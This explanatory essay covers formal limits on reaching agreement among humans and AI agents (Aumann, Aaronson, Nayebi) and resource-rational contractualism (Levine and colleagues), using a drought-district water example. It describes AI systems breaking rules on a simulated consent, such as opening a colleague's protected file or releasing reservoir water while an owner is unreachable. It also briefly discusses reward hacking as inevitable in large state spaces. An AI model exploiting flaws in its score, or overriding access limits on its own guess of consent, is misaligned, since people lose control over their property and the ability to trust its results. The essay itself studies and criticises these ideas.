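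Suppose the river will run dry if, and only if, both the groundwater and the mountain snow are low. Before the season, everyone gives low groundwater a probability of 1/2 and low snow an independent probability of 1/4. The farmers' hydrologist finds that the wells are low and puts the risk at 1/4. The conservation group's ecologist finds that the snow is low and puts the risk at 1/2. When the hydrologist announces his figure, the ecologist realises that the wells must be low, because otherwise he would have said 0. She announces a risk of 1, and he adopts it too. After two messages, they agree on a higher risk than either first estimated, whereas averaging their first estimates would have given 3/8.

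The theorem's short proof starts with $K$, everything the two people commonly know. The hydrologist's probability for the event must be the same whatever he observed within $K$, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event given $K$ is an average of these identical values, so it equals his probability. The same reasoning applies to the ecologist. Because they have a common prior, there is only one probability given $K$, so their probabilities must be equal.

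Aumann's theorem does not show how long people have to talk. As Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, recounts, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered this in 2005 for approximate agreement. Two people with a common prior can bring their estimates to within $\varepsilon$ of each other, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after a number of messages of the order of

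$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, this is 1,000 messages, ignoring constant factors. The number doesn't depend on how much either person knows. When a rational person estimates something on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected change in the estimate is always zero, so the squared changes add up to at most 1/4 on average. If each message that matters moves the estimate by about $\varepsilon$, there can be only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ such messages on average, and the chance of needing more than $1/\delta$ times that average is at most $\delta$.

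### Many people and many objectives

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, extends this to $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, who have to agree on $M$ objectives and may start with different priors. Each objective $f_j$ gives every possible state of the world a score from 0 to 1. In the drought district, one objective might be equity and another the health of the river. The agents exchange their estimates until every pair $i$ and $k$ satisfies, for every objective,

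$$\Pr\big(\,|\mathbb{E}_i[f_j] - \mathbb{E}_k[f_j]| \le \varepsilon\,\big) > 1-\delta,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_i[f_j]$ is the score that agent $i$ expects, given what she knows by then.

The most general result is a lower bound. For some objectives and priors, any way of communicating takes at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, even if the agents can compute without limit. In the 2025 version of the proof, Nayebi adds up the cost of agreement pair by pair, which is where the $N^2$ comes from.

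The bound is small for the district if one representative for each of the three groups and the water software have to agree on five objectives to within 0.05. Ignoring constants, they need 5 × 16 × 4.3, or about 350 bits, which is 350 yes-or-no answers. If 2,000 residents take part directly and there are 100 objectives, the bound is 1.7 billion bits. Computers can exchange that much in seconds, but each resident would have to answer about 860,000 questions.

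Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable". This follows if the number of objectives is astronomically large, for instance because people want a separate standard for every possible situation. If there are a few dozen objectives, the general bound alone does not make agreement infeasible for machines.

A stronger bound applies to agents who start with different priors, change their minds gradually, and settle on a common prior before they discuss the objectives. Let $D$ be the number of possible states and $\nu$ the distance between two agents' priors. If the hydrologist initially gives a dry summer a probability of 0.3 and the ecologist gives it 0.5, $\nu$ is 0.2 for the dry summer plus 0.2 for the wet one, or 0.4. In the worst case, such agents need on the order of

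$$M N^2\,\big[D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)\big]$$

bits. Recording the water in the reservoir and each of the four villages in ten bands gives 100,000 states. With a $\nu$ of 0.4, the four negotiators now need 3.2 million bits instead of 350.

### How long is long enough?

Agreement is always possible in this model. Nayebi's method takes one objective at a time. The agents exchange estimates until their beliefs are compatible with some common prior, adopt that prior, and then continue with Aaronson's procedure. The number of messages is at most of the order of

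$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

The high powers of $M$ and $N$ come partly from keeping the total risk of failure below $\delta$. The method divides $\delta$ among $M$ objectives and about $N^2$ pairs of agents, and the required communication grows with the inverse square of each share, which contributes a factor of $M^2N^4$. Going through the objectives one by one contributes another factor of $M$, and passing messages around a ring, the slowest network, contributes $N^3$.

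The table gives both terms for the district, again without constants.

| Case | Finding a common prior | Agreeing after that |
|---|---|---|
| Five objectives, four agents, $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$ | 8 million | 328 billion |
| One objective instead of five | 1.6 million | 2.6 billion |
| Two agents instead of four | 2 million | 2.6 billion |
| $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$ | 8 million | 20 billion |
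| Three water bands instead of ten | 19,440 | 328 billion |

Nayebi says the upper and lower bounds closely match, up to polynomial terms in $M$, $N$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. At this scale, those terms account for nearly all of the communication. The lower bound of 3.2 million bits and the upper bound of 328 billion messages differ by a factor of about 100,000. For two agents who share a prior and have one objective, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ of 0.1, the general formula's upper bound is 1.28 million messages, while Aaronson's is 1,000. The formulas are therefore a poor guide to how long a water council meeting would last, but they are more useful for comparing changes, such as going from five objectives to one.

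### When thinking takes time

So far the agents could work out instantly what every message implied. Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power, who can score any given state and draw random samples from what another agent initially believed. To interpret a message, such an agent has to estimate what the sender would have said in other circumstances, which depends on what the sender had heard before. Each further message multiplies the number of samples. If the agents draw $B$ samples at every branch, where $B$ is at least $40/\varepsilon$, the time needed after they have found a common prior grows roughly as

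$$B^{\,9M^2N^7/(\delta\varepsilon)^2}.$$

Finding the common prior adds another term, which is exponential in the number of states.

In one of Nayebi's examples, two agents have a common prior, a single objective, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both equal to 1/2. They only have to agree to within half the length of the scale, about half the time, but their conversation must also be hard to tell apart from one between ideal reasoners. By a stricter formula for this case, they need about $10^{10^{13.28}}$ samples and evaluations. That number has some 19 trillion digits, compared with 80 for the number of atoms in the universe.

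This upper bound on one method shows that the method is useless in practice, but not that bounded agents always need so long. However, Nayebi proves a lower bound for methods of this kind, using two agents whose priors differ by only about $e^{-D}$. Detecting the difference takes on the order of $e^{D}$ samples, which is about 485 million for only 20 states.

A difference that small changes the agents' expected scores by at most about $e^{-D}$, unless one of them learns something that makes the rare state likely. They can usually ignore it when they need only an average, but it matters if the rare state is a disaster, like the empty tank that random samples of paths tend to miss. Nayebi infers that "reward hacking", where a system exploits flaws in its score, is inevitable in large state spaces. The theorem supports the weaker claim that sampling can miss rare states where the score is wrong.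 The system would still have to find such a state and gain by exploiting it. Nayebi sensibly advises overseers to concentrate their checks on the situations where mistakes would do most harm, because they can't cover everything evenly.

### Agreement about what?

Agents in this framework agree when they expect nearly the same score on each objective. The objectives are fixed from the start. If the farmers and the conservation group both expect schedule A to score 0.2 for river health, they agree in Nayebi's sense, even if the farmers don't care about the river and the conservationists care about nothing else. They might also agree that a schedule will score 0.7 for equity, measured as one minus the Gini index, while the farmers insist that this measure has nothing to do with equity.

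Nayebi applies the framework to language models, treating helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as objectives and people's ratings as messages about them. This works if raters disagree about whether an answer is harmless because they have different information about its effects. If they mean different things by "harmless", they are not estimating the same function, and further conversation may only clarify how they differ.

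The framework can also cover decisions by setting an objective to 1 if an action is best and 0 otherwise, but "best" again refers to one utility function for everybody. The bounds therefore apply to the effort of resolving factual disagreement once people have chosen their standards. A designer should not cite them for moral disagreement, which may be easier, harder or impossible to resolve.

People with different values can still work together on a factual question about values, such as whether all the groups would accept schedule B if they had time to discuss it. The farmers and the conservationists may have different evidence about this, and they can pool it.

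### Escaping the worst case

A lower bound of this kind shows that some problems are hard, but the district's problem may not be one of them, since the hydrologist and the ecologist needed just two messages. Nayebi's working principle, restated in a talk in June 2026, is that people should avoid in practice what is inefficient even for ideal cooperative reasoners. That is a reason to avoid setting up problems with the structure of the worst case, and there are several ways to do so.

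The most effective approach is to limit what people have to agree on. Cutting five objectives to one reduces the second term in the upper bound by a factor of 125. Nayebi recommends looking for small sets of values that people can readily accept, and names as a candidate *corrigibility*, which means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. The district could similarly limit the talks to a minimum supply of drinking water and a minimum river flow, and leave the rest to a vote. But whoever shortens the list decides which concerns people will not discuss. If they drop river health, the agreement will cover little that the conservation group cares about.

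Sending representatives also helps. With four people negotiating instead of ten, the second term shrinks by a factor of about 600. That factor overstates the benefit, because each representative has to find out what her own group thinks, and the group may be as divided as the district.

The groups could also start by accepting the same rainfall records and forecasting model. If this gives them a common prior, the first term disappears. Grouping the water levels into wider bands also reduces that term, but if the bands are too wide, a village with enough to drink falls in the same band as one without.

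Finally, the parties may not need similar estimates. If the farmers expect C to score 0.5 and the conservationists expect 0.9, but both prefer it to the alternatives, they can adopt it now. Nayebi suggests studying whether agreeing on a particular measure of risk would take less communication than agreeing on full expectations.

### Aiming for the agreement people would reach

Even a short negotiation can take too long when a decision is urgent. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI system should usually approximate an agreement instead of securing one. *Contractualism* is the view that what people should do depends on what they would agree to under suitable conditions. For Levine and colleagues, the relevant agreement is one that each party expects to be better than its best alternative, and that involves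 no deception, manipulation or coercion. Under ideal conditions, rational people with perfect information and unlimited time would negotiate it.

The system has a set of methods for making good use of limited time and computing power. Each method gives up some accuracy to save effort, and they differ in how the negotiation takes place and what it settles.

| What it settles | Real negotiation | Simulated negotiation | Stored result |
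|---|---|---|---|
| One particular case | ad hoc negotiation | virtual bargaining | precedent |
| How much each person's welfare counts | negotiated weights | modelling implied valuation | stored welfare weights |
| A rule for many cases | negotiated rules | universalization | stored rules |

Real negotiation comes closest to the ideal but takes the most time and effort. A citizens' assembly can discuss one case, a public health body can decide what weights to use when distributing scarce treatment, and a legislature can bargain over rules. Levine and colleagues consider negotiation most important in new situations where many parties need a definite agreement. The AI system then has to detect that it should ask people, and could perhaps help run the discussion.

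In *virtual bargaining*, the system lists everyone the decision affects, models what each of them wants, and simulates the negotiation. A detailed version includes each person's particular interests and alternatives. A simpler one makes reasonable guesses about missing details, or picks the option with the highest total benefit.

*Modelling implied valuation* means working out what someone would infer from a decision about how much his welfare counts. If the truck passes the village of 25 people three times without stopping, the villagers will conclude that the district gives them almost no weight. A system can avoid decisions that imply a weight nobody would accept this way, without simulating a whole negotiation.

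*Universalization* means considering what would happen if everyone followed the same rule. One farmer who pumps at noon does little harm, but sixty would lower the river, so the system would not permit pumping at noon. Levine and colleagues report that this approach has shown promise in experiments where AI agents share a limited resource.

Reusing stored results takes even fewer resources. A system can follow a *precedent* by finding the most similar earlier case, and Levine and colleagues regard ordinary training on examples with human judgments as a version of this. It can also apply *stored welfare weights*, adding up everyone's expected benefit using weights that people settled earlier. Levine and colleagues suggest equal weights as a reasonable default. Applying a *stored rule*, such as a ban on irrigation at noon, takes the fewest resources.

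The methods are connected because a rule is meant to stand in for an agreement. In one of the paper's examples, a town bans noise after ten at night, but on New Year's Eve all the affected neighbours have agreed to a late party. A police officer who doesn't know this will reasonably enforce the ban. A system that has information about the agreement and the ban's purpose can recommend an exception. When circumstances change permanently, the system can return to a slower method and store a new rule.

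### Which method, and when?

Levine and colleagues suggest one way to make the choice precise. Let $m$ be a method, $x_m$ the arrangement it leads to, $\Delta u_i$ the gain to person $i$ compared with no cooperation, and $C$ the cost of using the method. The system should choose the $m$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_i \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\Big].$$

This is the product of gains used in bargaining theory. With the court's guarantee to the river, it was 35 for schedule B and 50 for C. Suppose a stored rule selects B with no penalty. Virtual bargaining carries a penalty of 5, finds C with a probability of 0.8, and otherwise selects B. Its expected result is 47 − 5 = 42, which is higher than the rule's 35, so it is worth using. If the penalty were 15, the result would be 32, and the system should follow the rule.

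The formula can treat groups unfairly because its result depends on the units they use. A product of gains normally gives the same ranking in any units, but subtracting a penalty for effort changes this. If every group halves its scale, the products fall to 4.4 and 6.3, and virtual bargaining with a penalty of 5 is no longer worthwhile, although nobody's opinion has changed. A group that reports on a longer scale will get more careful treatment. The product can also shrink as more people benefit. If one person gains 0.5, the product is 0.5, but if ten people gain 0.5 each, it is about 0.001, so the system would put less effort into a case because it helps more people.

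Taking the logarithm of the product before subtracting the cost would solve both problems, provided everyone gains something. Changing the units then adds the same constant to every method's score, so it doesn't affect the choice. Levine and colleagues present their formula as only one possibility, and say that researchers still have to model each method's cost and accuracy.

### Four prompts and 370 stories

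Levine and colleagues tested a simpler procedure on four language models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They first wrote 130 stories to develop their prompts, adapting material from earlier research on people's moral judgments. In the stories, a stranger offers a man money to do something to his neighbour's property. In the easy cases, the man would earn less than $20 and do serious damage, such as breaking all the windows. In the hard cases, he would earn over $1 million for something trivial, such as sticking a few plastic forks in the lawn. The neighbour would presumably agree to the forks in return for a share of the money.

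The main test used 120 easy and 120 hard stories about AI agents. In one, an agent has to decide whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when the colleague who owns it can't be reached. Each model answered yes or no under four different prompts:

- The minimal prompt asked only for a moral recommendation.
- The rule-based prompt told the model to find a few obvious rules and apply them.
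- The virtual bargaining prompt told it to simulate what the people involved would agree to for their mutual benefit.
- The resource-rational prompt told it to choose between rules and virtual bargaining. It should use rules if the case was standard or the stakes were low, and bargaining if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate.

The researchers measured effort by the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the output. Rule-based thinking used few tokens but did badly on the hard cases. Virtual bargaining was almost always right but used the most tokens. The resource-rational prompt fell between the two in token use. With it, models usually applied rules to the easy cases, where all the prompts led to nearly perfect answers, and used bargaining more often on the hard ones. The minimal prompt used very few tokens and was reasonably accurate, though noticeably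 less so on the hard cases. The resource-rational prompt helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most, so stronger models may gain little from it.

The results show that a prompt can make a model vary its effort with the case, but they provide much less evidence about whether its decisions are acceptable. Levine and colleagues used the ideal of mutual benefit to set the correct answers, and in the bargaining prompt they told the models to pursue the same ideal and ignore other ideas about morality. In the rule-based prompt, they told the models to ensure that nobody broke a rule, so that prompt was bound to do badly where the correct answer was to break one.

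The selection of cases is also a problem, because the right answer was to break the rule in every hard case and follow it in every easy one. A model that broke rules whenever a case looked unusual and the benefits looked large would have scored perfectly without simulating any negotiation. A better test would include unusual, high-stakes cases in which the owner would refuse, perhaps because the protected file contains her medical records. Gemini 2.5 Flash also helped write the stories and then took the test.

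The researchers call for a wider range of dilemmas and methods, and for cases representative of those AI agents encounter. They also say more work is needed to confirm that the extra effort caused the better answers.

### A routine delivery and an unexpected request

Suppose the drought district's council has decided that the truck must go first to any village below 120 litres per person. One morning the village of 260 people is at 115 and the others are well above the limit. The case is ordinary, so the software applies the rule and sends the truck there without simulating what the four villages would say, since that would add nothing.

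That night, the fishing village downstream reports that thousands of fish are trapped in shrinking pools and asks for an extra release from the reservoir before dawn. No rule covers this, the stakes are high for the village, and the farmers' representative isn't answering her phone. By the test in the resource-rational prompt, the software should use virtual bargaining.

The software might estimate that the release is worth 6 to the village, 2 to the conservation group and −0.5 to the farmers, who lose irrigation water. The farmers would have no reason to agree. But if the village pays them for the water, the gains might be 5 for the village, 2 for the conservation group and 0.5 for the farmers. Everybody is better off, so the software can recommend the release on condition that the village pays. If similar requests keep coming, the council can discuss them with all the groups and turn the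 result into a rule.

If the village has no money to pay the farmers, a bargain for mutual benefit leaves the fish to die, even though the village would lose twelve times as much as the farmers would save. A rule that added up everyone's welfare with equal weights would allow the release whether or not the village could pay. The toolbox includes such a rule as an easy-to-compute approximation of the bargain, but when the village cannot pay, the two methods give opposite answers, and some residents will think the approximation gives the right one.

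Levine and colleagues allow for other ideals, such as principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The village could argue that it is unreasonable to sacrifice a season's catch to preserve a little irrigation for the farmers. The designer has to choose one of these ideals before the software can approximate it.

### Would real people accept it?

When the farmers wake up, they may say that they would never have agreed. The neighbours in the New Year's Eve example had consented, but the software only simulated the farmers' consent. A simulation may give a good reason for acting at three in the morning, but the farmers have not made a promise that anyone can hold them to.

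Levine and colleagues suggest ways to involve real people in future work. Several AI systems could each represent a stakeholder in a debate, and a human committee could accept or reject the bargains they reach. Only accepted bargains would go into the training of the final system. This would raise the usual questions about who sits on the committee. Developers could also take rules from democratic institutions and local communities, and collect examples from professional mediators.

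The district could check the simulations more directly by taking past requests that the groups actually answered, hiding those answers from the software, and seeing whether its simulations predict them. If the simulations are right in all of 30 randomly chosen cases, the council can be 95% confident that they go wrong less than about 10% of the time on requests of that kind. The check provides little evidence about requests unlike any the district has had before, which are the ones that most need virtual bargaining. The software should therefore prefer actions that people can undo or compensate for, and report each one the next morning.

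A group may also accept a single exception but reject a policy of making such exceptions. The virtual bargaining prompt instructs the model to assume that its answer won't necessarily set a precedent, because the parties can renegotiate each new case. But the toolbox also includes precedents, and a system that handles thousands of requests will treat similar ones alike. An owner might be glad that someone opened her file once to save a project, and still object to software that opens files whenever it predicts she won't mind. Universalization would bring out this objection. So before a system breaks a rule, it should consider whether the parties would accept both this exception and a policy of making similar ones.

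### Who gets the careful treatment?

Weak parties can lose out before any bargaining starts, when the system chooses which method to use. Suppose the software measures stakes by the total amount of water. A shortfall of 50 litres per person in the village of 25 comes to 1,250 litres, about 2% of a full truck, so the software treats it as minor and applies a standing rule. The same shortfall per person in the village of 1,050 comes to 52,500 litres and gets a full simulation, even though the stakes for each villager are identical. The software should measure stakes by the loss to the worst-affected person, at least for basic needs.

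The software may also model some parties more accurately than others. It can use the positions that a farmers' association publishes, but for the fishing village it may have to rely on guesses about what such villages usually want. Even in an accurate simulation, strong parties do well because they have better alternatives if the talks fail.

Levine and colleagues present contractualism as a way to avoid domination, where one party imposes its view on the others. They also want personal AI agents to be only "reasonably steerable", so that an agent working for one farmer would refuse to cause severe or permanent harm to others. These limits exclude the worst abuses but do not correct for unequal bargaining power. An agreement reached without coercion can still favor the side that had less to lose by walking away. The district could reduce this problem by measuring gains from a fair minimum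 for everyone, as the court did for the river, instead of from what each party could get on its own.

### Does choosing cost more than it saves?

Choosing a method takes computation too. Suppose applying a rule takes 300 tokens, virtual bargaining takes 1,500, and choosing between them takes 200. If one request in a hundred needs bargaining, a hundred requests use 30,000 tokens with rules alone, 150,000 with bargaining every time, and 51,200 if the agent chooses a method for each request.

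Choosing uses far fewer tokens than always bargaining in this example. It would use more only if over five sixths of the requests needed bargaining. Compared with rules alone, the district uses an extra 21,200 tokens for each unusual request it handles properly, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer could make a village lose its catch. But the calculation assumes that the software recognises the unusual request. If it mistakes the stranded fish for a routine complaint, it will save 1,200 tokens but apply the wrong rule.

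Levine and colleagues propose using reinforcement learning to train systems in advance to choose well, with a reward that counts both accuracy and effort. This moves most of the effort to training. More simply, the district could have the council list the requests that count as routine. The software would then check each request against the list, which takes almost no computation, and treat any that aren't on it as unusual.

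Real negotiation also takes people's time, which is a bigger concern than the tokens software uses. A public meeting takes an evening from everyone who attends. The district can't hold one for each truckload, but it can hold one for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as a new dam, and for rules that the software will apply thousands of times. Spending a few evenings to reach real agreement on a rule is worthwhile if the rule saves the district a thousand negotiations.
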